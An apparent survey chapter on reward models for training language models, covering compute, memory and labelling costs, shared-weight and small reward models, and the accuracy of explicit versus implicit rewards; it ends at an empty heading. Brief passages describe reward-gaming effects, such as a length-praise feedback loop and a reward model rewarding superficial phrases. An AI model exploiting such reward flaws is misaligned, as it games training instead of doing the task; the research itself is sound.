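A developer who tags text before pretraining must decide in advance what will matter. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that adding a new label later means starting pretraining again. They replaced the two tags with 844 features that describe the upcoming text, which a developer can turn on or off when the model writes. The features came from the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3, and a GPT-5.6 model helped remove the unclear ones. Their model has 3 billion parameters and reads the features through a separate channel that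 the text can't alter. Gemma 3 describes the text without grading it, and the developer can decide after pretraining which features are desirable.

### Written feedback in place of tags

A tag carries no more information than a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two reviews, one describing an answer as correct but redundant and the other describing it as compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8, though they require different changes. The researchers therefore trained a model on the reviews themselves.

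In the first stage, the model writes answers and a reviewer comments on them. Each training example puts the comment first, then the question, then the answer, and the model learns to predict the answer. It thus learns what sort of answer gets what sort of comment. To get a good answer, the user puts a favorable comment in front of the question. Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. In the ideal case,

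policy(answer | comment) ∝ reference(answer) × P(comment | answer)

Suppose the original model writes answer A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reviewer would say "correct and clear" about A 10% of the time and about B 90% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer gives 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B. Dividing each product by their sum shows that the policy conditioned on this comment writes A 31% of the time and B 69% of the time. This is the formula for the best policy in DPO, with β = 1 and the logarithm of the comment's probability as the reward, but nobody has to compute that reward.

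In the second stage, the model writes each answer to follow a favorable comment, such as "correct and clear", and the reviewer then comments on the result. If the reviewer calls the answer confused, the new training example pairs it with "confused", so a failed attempt still provides a correctly labeled example of a bad answer.

The first stage of training the feedback-conditional policy raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0 to 28.8, while fine-tuning only on correct answers raised it to 30.4. The second stage raised the policy's average to 38.7, about equal to the 38.4 that GRPO reached with numerical scores from the same reviewer. On general reasoning, the policy reached 47.8 and the best method using numerical scores reached 47.5.

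The comments affected the model's accuracy. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH-500 problems when the comment was favorable and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent. This is some evidence against the doubt about a "5 stars" label, at least where quality means correctness.

However, comments about length created a runaway loop, even without a numerical reward. When the model aimed for praise such as "concise", it wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and the next update made them shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove these comments from the set the model aimed for.

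The method depends heavily on its reviewer, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that wrote every comment in both stages. The policy never trained on a scalar reward, but scores and answer checks still shaped its data. The researchers checked answers for correctness to pick one right and one wrong answer to each problem in the first stage, and they used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favorable.

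### Using the comment to fix the answer

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on written critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a feedback-conditional policy treats the comment as a goal and doesn't use it to identify which part of a failed answer was wrong. If the reviewer writes "the third step divides by zero", the model learns to associate the comment with the whole answer rather than with the third step.

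Alternatively, the model can read the comment and try again. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes training the model to produce the corrected answer on its first attempt, without seeing the comment. This is called self-distillation because the model with the comment acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared giving the teacher a reference solution with giving it a step-by-step critique of the model's own solution. The model trained with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward. They explain that a reference solution differs from the model's attempt in phrasing and approach, so using one pushes the model to change every token, including those in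 correct steps, while a critique of the attempt can leave the correct steps alone.

Training went better when the feedback pointed to where the answer went wrong, which supports the complaint about "Paris, the capital of Canada". But the step-by-step critiques came from a separate, frozen critic.

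## What a second model costs

One argument for building the reward into the policy is that a second model is expensive. A developer may have to pretrain it, fine-tune it on preference data, keep it in memory while the policy trains, and run it on every answer the policy writes. Pretraining is by far the most expensive of these steps, but a developer can skip it by starting the reward model as a copy of an existing language model.

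### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Engineers often estimate the computation in training with a rule of thumb: 6 operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is one of the model's weights. Running the model on a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight should change takes about 4 more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, this gives

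6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Suppose the developer then turns a copy of this model into a reward model with 100,000 preference pairs. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, including its prompt, the pairs contain 200 million tokens, and fine-tuning takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

Copying the language model to make a reward model already saves the cost of pretraining a second one. Removing the reward model altogether saves only another 0.01% of that cost.

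OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT support the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. The last two together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

The rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the compute used to train the reward model, which neither of those figures covers. If all 33,000 prompts had come with nine answers and every text had filled the model's 2,000-token limit, training the 6-billion-weight reward model would have taken about 0.25 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the compute by handling all the pairs from one prompt together, so the model had to process each answer only once.

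By the same estimate, a reward model of 175 billion weights would have taken at most about 7 petaflop/s-days to train. Using it would have taken more computation than training it. Ouyang and colleagues report that a reward model and a value model of that size would have greatly increased the computation needed for PPO.

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) reports how long each stage of the InstructGPT recipe took with Microsoft's training software. For a 13-billion-weight policy on eight NVIDIA A100 processors, supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, reward-model training 15 minutes and reinforcement learning 10.8 hours. For a 66-billion-weight policy on 64 processors, reward-model training took 5 minutes of the 9-hour total. These reward models had only 350 million weights, and training one as large as the policy would have taken much longer. When the policy had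 1.3 billion weights, training even the small reward model took about 8% of the total time.

### Memory during training

In the usual setup, a model in training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model needs only 2, for the weight itself. The 16 bytes consist of 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the change it needs), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the training algorithm keeps.

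With 7 billion parameters in each model, PPO's four networks need 252 GB:

| Network | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | in training | 112 GB |
| Value model | in training | 112 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 14 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 14 GB |

Dropping the reward model saves 14 GB, or about 6% of the total, while dropping the value model, as GRPO does, saves 112 GB, or 44%. A developer who is short of memory should therefore remove the value model first. Letting the policy grade itself, as in URPO, then reduces the remaining 140 GB to 126 GB. DPO also needs 126 GB, for the policy and the reference model.

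A smaller reward model adds even less memory. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion weights and would need 2,800 GB by this calculation, while its reward model would need 12 GB.

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network must store until it has computed its gradients. The memory they need grows with the length of the text and the number of answers in a batch. Gwern had two consumer graphics cards for the music experiments, while OpenAI had used eight data-center processors. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes cutting the PPO batch from 512 episodes to 18 to fit in the cards' memory.

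Published measurements agree reasonably well with the calculation. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied PPO with Meta's Llama 7B on eight A100s. The software divided the precise weight copies and running averages among the eight processors, so each trained parameter took 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes on each processor. That gives 77 GB for the policy and value model and 28 GB for the frozen models, or 105 GB per processor. The paper reports 111.8 GB, plus about 101 GB for activations. Santacroce and colleagues scaled these numbers up from a smaller model because the full version did not fit on their machine.

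### One scoring pass or a written verdict

A reward model with a scalar head scores an answer in one forward pass, without computing gradients. This takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10¹³ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens.

The reward model's share of the total operations depends on what else has to run. Suppose all four PPO networks are the same size and PPO uses each batch for one update. Per parameter and token, writing the answer takes 2 operations, the reward, reference and value models take 2 each to read it, and updating the policy and the value model takes 6 each. The reward model accounts for 2 of these 20 operations, or 10%. In GRPO, which has no value model, it accounts for 2 of 12, or 17%. If PPO makes several updates with the same batch, the reward model's share is smaller.

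A judge that reasons in writing takes much more compute and time. If it reads the same 1,000 tokens and then writes 4,000 of its own, it processes five times as many tokens. The time increases even more, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one. For every token it writes, the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory again.

An A100 with 80 GB of memory can fetch about 2 trillion bytes per second, so fetching 14 GB of weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The weights must be fetched once for each token written, so writing 4,000 tokens takes about 28 seconds. Reading the 1,000-token answer takes about 0.14 seconds if the processor performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its peak. Developers narrow this gap by having the judge write many verdicts at once, so that each fetch of the weights produces a token for every verdict.

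Yao and colleagues describe the same problem with the policy's own answers. Generating them accounted for only about 20% of the computation in reinforcement learning, but it can take a large part of the time. With a policy of 1.3 billion weights, generation took most of the time.

Self-grading saves the memory that a second set of weights would need, but the shared weights still have to process the answer and produce a verdict. How much computation this takes depends on the form of the verdict. A self-grading policy that reports only the probability of "Yes" needs a single pass, like a scalar head. One that writes a long critique can need more computation than a separate reward model of the same size, and averaging several verdicts multiplies the computation.

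### One backbone with adapters

A developer can keep the reward model separate and still share most of its weights with the language model, usually by adding an adapter, a small set of new weights that changes the behavior of a frozen model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. Two thin matrices of rank 128, which Santacroce and colleagues used, contain 1.05 million, or one-sixteenth as many.

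When the policy and the value model are trained with adapters, all four large networks stay frozen. At two bytes per weight, four frozen copies of a model with 7 billion weights should need 56 GB, and Santacroce and colleagues measured 53.2 GB per processor.

Most of this is duplication. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so after training only an adapter, the two differ only in that adapter. Switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model. Switching off the value model's adapter likewise recovers the reward model it started from, so only two large networks are needed instead of four.

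Santacroce and colleagues then merged the remaining two into one network, which they call Hydra, with a next-token head and a scalar head. They trained it on preference pairs, teaching it to imitate the preferred answer in each pair and training the scalar head on both answers. During reinforcement learning, one adapter turns this network into the policy and another into the value model. With both adapters off, it supplies the reward and the reference probabilities. The networks and adapters together took up 15.9 GB per processor.

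The memory this freed let each processor handle four answers at a time instead of one, and the time per answer fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. With Llama 7B, Hydra had an average win rate of 55.5% when GPT-4 compared the quality of answers on four datasets, while PPO with four networks and adapters had 50.7%. With OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta, Hydra did worse than PPO, averaging 52.3% to PPO's 56.6% on two datasets. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model doesn't have enough capacity for both jobs.

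They also tried a single adapter for both the policy and the value model. It saved only another 1.6 GB, and the average win rate with Llama 7B fell to 46.5%, below that of the model before reinforcement learning. Training was so unstable that they needed several attempts to find workable settings.

Hydra shares weights, as Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to in 2019, but keeps the shared weights and scalar head frozen during reinforcement learning, so the policy can't change its own reward. The main restriction is that every training example must come with a worse answer for comparison.

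### Scoring from stored representations

The reward model can be even smaller if it doesn't take text as input. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a frozen language model's internal representation of each finished answer, a list of 2,048 numbers. Their three-layer network had fewer than 600,000 parameters, which take up about 1 MB of memory.

Training a reward model on stored representations of 10,000 examples and testing it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, as a reward model with an adapter took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor. One standard test, which picks the best of 500 answers to each prompt, requires 6 million scoring passes. These can take a reward model with 2 billion weights over 100 hours on one graphics processor, but scoring from stored representations usually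 takes less than a minute.

The small networks were about as accurate as Gemma 2B on harmlessness preferences. On helpfulness, they were less accurate, and Gemma benefited more from additional and better labels. The small networks did as well or better when there were few labels or when 40% to 45% of the labels were wrong. All the labels came from an existing reward model with simulated errors, so real human mistakes might affect the comparison differently.

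Sun and colleagues point out that a language model already computes these representations as it writes, so scoring doesn't need a second pass through a large model. In their experiments, however, Gemma 2B also supplied the representations for answers written by two larger models, and it had to read those answers separately.

A small scorer trained on the policy's internal representations might become less accurate during reinforcement learning, because those representations change as the policy's weights change. The scorer could instead use the representations of the frozen reference model, which already processes each answer to compute the KL penalty, so this would take almost no extra computation. The developer would then have a fixed reward without a second full-size reward network, but the scorer could only use information in the frozen model's representations.

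### Small models and repeated scoring

A developer who uses a reward model only for training stops paying to run it when training ends. Some systems also use one to choose among answers for each user or to filter data, so the costs continue. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) therefore built TinyRM, a family of reward models with 150 million or 400 million parameters.

TinyRM has a different architecture from the policy. A chatbot's language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word can't use anything that comes later. TinyRM is based on ModernBERT, a bidirectional model, which uses the text on both sides of each word. ModernBERT's pretraining task was to fill in hidden words. Pan turned preference judgments into the same task by showing the model an instruction, two answers and the words "The better option is choice", followed by a hidden number.

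This table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists of 400 million weights | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one general model of 400 million weights | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion weights | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The specialists came close to a model 175 times as large, and slightly surpassed it on reasoning. But the comparison favors them because they saw both answers at once, whereas RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer separately. Each specialist also handled only one subject area, and a single model trained on all the areas did much worse. Averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model either. Chat was the weakest area, though extra training on conversations raised its score to 83.9%.

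A model that only picks the better of two answers also has more to read. Comparing every pair among eight answers means reading 56 answers. Even so, a model with 400 million weights can do this with less than half the computation that a model with 7 billion weights needs to read the eight answers once.

A second model whose architecture differs from the policy's can't start from the policy's weights, so it needs its own pretraining. Pan could use a public model that someone else has already pretrained. Pretraining a new one with 400 million weights on 2 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, about 6% of the compute needed to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. That is hundreds of times the compute needed to fine-tune a copy of the policy, but the second model might then make different mistakes from the policy.

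*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of scoring passes rather than the size of the model. A frozen language model writes the text while a reward model adjusts its next-token probabilities. Earlier systems ran the reward model separately for each likely next token. With ten candidates at each step, a 100-token answer needs 1,000 passes. The new reward model scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass, so the same answer needs 100. The average time per Reddit summary fell from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

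### The cost of human labels

Human judgments can cost far more than the computing needed to train on them. If a person takes three minutes to compare two answers and earns $20 an hour, each comparison costs $1, and 100,000 of them cost $100,000. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter reward model on those pairs would take about 23 hours on one A100 at 10¹⁴ operations per second. That would cost less than $100 at about $4 per processor per hour, the price Yao and colleagues give for Microsoft's cloud service in 2023.

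This conclusion would hold even if the assumed pay and speed were off by a lot. Even at Gwern's pace of 200 pairs an hour, the labels would cost $10,000. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors but had only one person label most comparisons to save money, which made it harder to find out where people disagreed.

DPO and URPO don't avoid the cost of collecting preference data, because they learn from preference pairs too. Having a language model make the comparisons instead of people saves money, but the reward then depends on that model's judgment. Sun and colleagues put the price of 12,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 at $20, so 100,000 would cost about $170.

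### Paying for extra reward pretraining

Some developers have made their reward models more expensive to train so that the models need fewer human labels later. They add a stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from a very large number of cheap comparisons.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this preference model pretraining. They built comparisons from Reddit, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The extra stage made later fine-tuning more accurate, even on tasks that bore little resemblance to these sites. It helped most when there were fewer than about 10,000 pairs for fine-tuning. With 500 pairs, it clearly helped only models with more than about 1 billion parameters.

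Askell and colleagues found that training on good and bad labels worked better than training on rankings. They turned each ranked pair into two new comparisons. The better text had to score higher with the label "good" than with "bad", and the worse text had to score higher with "bad". After this training, accuracy was about 5 points higher than after training on rankings when the model was fine-tuned on 500 pairs, and 2 points higher with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order of quality, which it then has to unlearn when a new task ranks texts differently.

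Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, did this on a much larger scale at Alibaba. They collected 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, labeled them using the site's votes, and trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on them. If each answer again had 1,000 tokens, this stage would take 1.26 × 10²¹ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is 150 times the compute needed for fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs, but only 1.5% of the compute needed for pretraining.

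They then fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets of different sizes, with and without the extra stage. The table shows how often it chose the better answer, in percent:

| Test | 7,000 pairs, without → with | 100,000 pairs, without → with | 800,000 pairs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
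| Preferences of chatbot users | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

On all three tests, 7,000 pairs with the extra pretraining stage gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it, but worse results than 800,000 pairs without it. The datasets also differ in content and quality, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many labels the stage saves. The results suggest that it can make up for many missing labels when a developer has few, and that it adds less when labels are plentiful.

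As the pretraining data grew, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the tests with objectively correct answers, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. No model kept improving at predicting people's subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason, since the models relied less on an answer's length with more training, but some of the tests favored longer answers. In Alibaba's training with GRPO, using the extra stage raised scores on internal evaluations by 4% to 8%.

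Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, found a way to do this stage without votes or any other judgments of quality. Their method, POLAR, starts with answers to the same prompts from many different language models. The reward model reads two answers at a time and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model. If A₁ and A₂ come from one model and B from another, the loss is

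−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "from the same model" in place of "preferred by a person". A developer can generate any amount of this data by running existing models.

A reward model that can recognize an answer's source may not recognize a good one, so it is then fine-tuned on human rankings. People rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model gives the policy's answer a higher reward the more it resembles a reference answer written by a person or a strong model.

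The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR chose the preferred answer in 81.0% of science and technology comparisons, versus 54.8% for the best earlier reward models, and in 85.5% of creative writing comparisons, versus 57.9%. On average, it was 5.8 points more accurate than WorldPM, which has 72 billion parameters. Policies trained with POLAR's rewards also improved. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3%.

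POLAR has an advantage in these accuracy comparisons because, unlike an ordinary reward model, it is given a good reference answer along with the answer it scores. Its smaller size saves memory and computation on every score, but each training prompt needs a reference answer, which someone has to write or pay to generate with a strong model.

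## Whether a built-in reward ranks answers as accurately

Taking the reward from the policy's own weights saves memory, but this isn't worthwhile if the reward ranks the worse answer higher more often than a separate reward model does. Researchers usually measure this with ranking accuracy, the fraction of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. A tie counts as half, so a model that scores every answer the same has an accuracy of 0.5.

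Most comparisons can't isolate the effect of building the reward in, because the models also differ in size or training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues removed these differences by starting an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model and training both on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model computes the reward by applying a scalar head to its representation of the finished answer, while the implicit one computes it from the answer's probability relative to its probability under the reference model.

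### How one training pair changes other scores

Razin and colleagues worked out how a single training step changes the score of an answer outside the training set. They assumed that the internal representations stay fixed and training changes only the last layer. This layer is the scalar head in the explicit model and the matrix that turns representations into logits in the implicit model.

For the explicit model, the new answer's score changes by

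change = η × g × ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

Each h is the list of numbers that represents a prompt and its answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying the numbers in matching positions of two lists and adding the results, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice.

Suppose "yes" is the chosen answer, with the representation (1.0, 0.2), and "no" is the rejected one, with (−1.0, 0.1). The difference is (2.0, 0.1). If "sure" has the representation (0.9, 0.3), its dot product with the difference is 1.83, so its score rises. If "never" has (−0.8, 0.2), the dot product is −1.58, so its score falls. The model learns something about both words without being trained on either, because language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

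For the implicit model, the formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. It multiplies the similarity of their contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

coefficient = match − p(new token in the training context) − p(training token in the new context) + overlap

Here "match" is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the product of a token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, especially when each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Rewarding one wording can then lower the score of another with the same meaning.

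Suppose the model answers a prompt with "yes" (probability 0.4), "sure" (0.3), "no" (0.2) or "never" (0.1). A training step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers the logit of "no" by 0.1. Because the probabilities must add to 1, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.077, that of "no" falls by 0.123, and those of "sure" and "never" each fall by 0.023. The implicit reward for "sure" has therefore fallen, and it is still no higher than the reward for "never".

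### Answers with unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this example. Their theorem assumes that the representations stay fixed, that every training and test answer is a single token, and that no test answer appeared as an answer in training. It also assumes that both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly and are trained by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

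Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training pairs perfectly. But the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training, however good its representations are. Training never changes the weights that produce the logits of unseen tokens, so it cannot make their rewards differ.

The explicit model can do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Its scalar head approaches the direction that separates the chosen representations from the rejected ones by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks at least the test pairs that this direction ranks correctly. There may be few such pairs if the representations don't reflect what makes an answer good.

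Real answers contain many tokens, most of them familiar from training, and real training changes the representations too. The theorem therefore identifies a possible cause of errors but doesn't predict how many there will be.

To test the idea, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four small language models on 80 prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed, in one of four fixed wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes". The rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these wordings perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then reworded the answers, for example as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". On the reworded answers, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.00, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

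An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something misleading. The choice of wordings may partly explain this. Both reworded agreements began with "My", as did two of the four rejected wordings in training. A model that had learned to make "My" an unlikely first word would give the agreements low scores. The theory describes this kind of superficial cue, but other rewordings might have produced a less extreme result.

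### Rewording, translation and new subjects

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained reward models on 2,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers with preferences from GPT-4. They tested the reward models on new pairs from the same dataset, on the same test answers after GPT-4.1 had reworded them or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They also trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions.

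The experiment also included a generative judge trained to answer "Yes" or "No", with the probability of "Yes" as its reward. The table shows average accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.666 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.616 |
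| Mathematics | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the built-in rewards, both on new pairs from the same dataset and on reworded answers (0.687 versus 0.579). These tests are similar because new pairs usually express familiar kinds of content in different words. The gap was smaller on French translations (0.645 versus 0.616).

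The implicit models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Most of that lead came from one mathematics test, where the implicit models scored 0.737 and the explicit models 0.513, about the same as guessing. The two kinds scored equally on another mathematics test, and on code the implicit models led by 0.830 to 0.754. Razin and colleagues' theory explains why implicit models should become less accurate when the wording changes. It doesn't explain why they do better when the subject changes, which the researchers leave for future work.

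A judge needs no added layer, so its reward is as built in as the implicit one, but its accuracy mostly followed the explicit model's. Like a scalar head, it produces a score only after processing the whole answer. The implicit reward's weakness therefore comes from scoring an answer by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a policy can avoid it by grading itself with a generated "Yes" or "No".

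### Larger training sets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap in an earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. One of them, Yong Lin, also worked on the later study. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Google's Gemma 2B and 7B and from Mistral-7B. Each model was trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on that dataset and five others.

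On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, but the average difference was only about 3 percentage points and the largest about 7. The implicit model was sometimes more accurate, as when Gemma 2B learned from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the implicit version was better by about one percentage point on two of the other datasets.

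Lin and colleagues also tested the Gemma 2B versions on RewardBench, whose reasoning section consists of mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on that section and the implicit one 71.7%, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, 50 times as many as in the later experiment. More examples might help an explicit model with unfamiliar subjects, and might help an implicit one on its own dataset by showing it more of the wordings used there.

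The amount of training data can't explain all of the results, though. After training on the 22,000 Arena conversations, the implicit model scored 73.6% on reasoning and the explicit model scored 62.0%. An explicit reward is usually the safer choice for ranking chat answers, but neither kind is reliably better on a new subject.

### Checking an answer and writing one

A different explanation for the gap is that checking an answer is easier than writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument to explain why training with a separate reward model often produces a better policy than DPO.

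The advantage is puzzling because a reward model contains no more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

In practice, using an explicit reward model raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 percentage points over training directly on human preference pairs. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used DPO's loss throughout, so the training algorithm couldn't cause the difference. The reward model learned from the same preference pairs and then ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy trained on the best and worst.

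Swamy and colleagues propose that a limited number of preference pairs is enough to learn a simple rule for recognizing good summaries, but not enough to learn directly how to write them. Reinforcement learning on the reward model then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

Two experiments tested this by making writing and checking about equally hard. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and the extra training with a reward model raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. A model would have to know the reference summary to compute this score, and could then copy it. The reward model brought no improvement in this experiment.

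Explicit reward models ranked answers most accurately, followed by rewards based on log-probability alone, and then DPO's implicit reward. The researchers suggest that a reward made of token probabilities is harder to learn because learning it amounts to learning how to write.

Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route takes little work, but finding a correct one can be very hard. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs of routes through networks of ten points, with one correct and one incorrect route in each pair.

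On new networks, the explicit reward models had an accuracy of 0.980 and the implicit reward models 0.993. But when used to write a route for each network, the implicit models produced no correct routes, even for networks from their training data.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. A model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A model that initially found a correct route once in a billion attempts could then rank routes perfectly while still finding a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

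The experiment rules out the idea that implicit reward models rank poorly because they must first learn to write good answers. It doesn't refute the argument about trained policies, because a policy does have to write answers. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why DPO policies perform worse. Implicit models may also need more preference pairs on such tasks, but the experiment used only one training-set size, so it couldn't test this.

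### Which part of the network to read

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a scalar head normally takes its input from the last one. An earlier layer may work better, because the last layers prepare the next-token prediction and may overwrite information about the text as a whole.

In 2020, the developer of a blog-writing bot reported evidence for this. The bot used a small network to predict a kind of human preference between texts. The network took its input from two layers of a frozen 42-layer language model, and the developer tried many combinations of layers. Layers 8 and 24 worked best. Networks that used a layer near the middle did much better than those that didn't, and the later layers were surprisingly unhelpful.

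The developer gave no measurements, and the language model's weights were frozen. In most explicit reward models, training can change the last layers to suit the scalar head, so reading from those layers may do less harm. The choice of layer probably matters more when the reward shares its weights with the policy, because the last layers must still predict tokens. A developer could also train the head to read a weighted mixture of layers instead of choosing one.

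Which tokens the head reads seems to matter less. Razin and colleagues had one explicit model average its last-layer representations over the whole answer instead of reading only the final one, and the pattern of results stayed much the same. It also stayed the same when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, so neither difference explains the gap.

Explicit reward models can also rely on superficial cues. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines one with about 7 billion weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the model's internal activity into thousands of features, which are often easier to interpret. Some features lowered the score when the answer contained a web address. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score.

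The training data help explain why the model penalizes links. In 940 pairs only the rejected answer contained a web address beginning with "https://", and in 199 pairs only the preferred one did. Always choosing the answer without the link would be right in 83% of these pairs, even though many links are useful. This was an old and fairly weak model, so newer ones may rely less on such rules. The features were harder to interpret in later layers, but this is weak evidence about which layer is best for predicting preferences.

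### Scores on RewardBench 2

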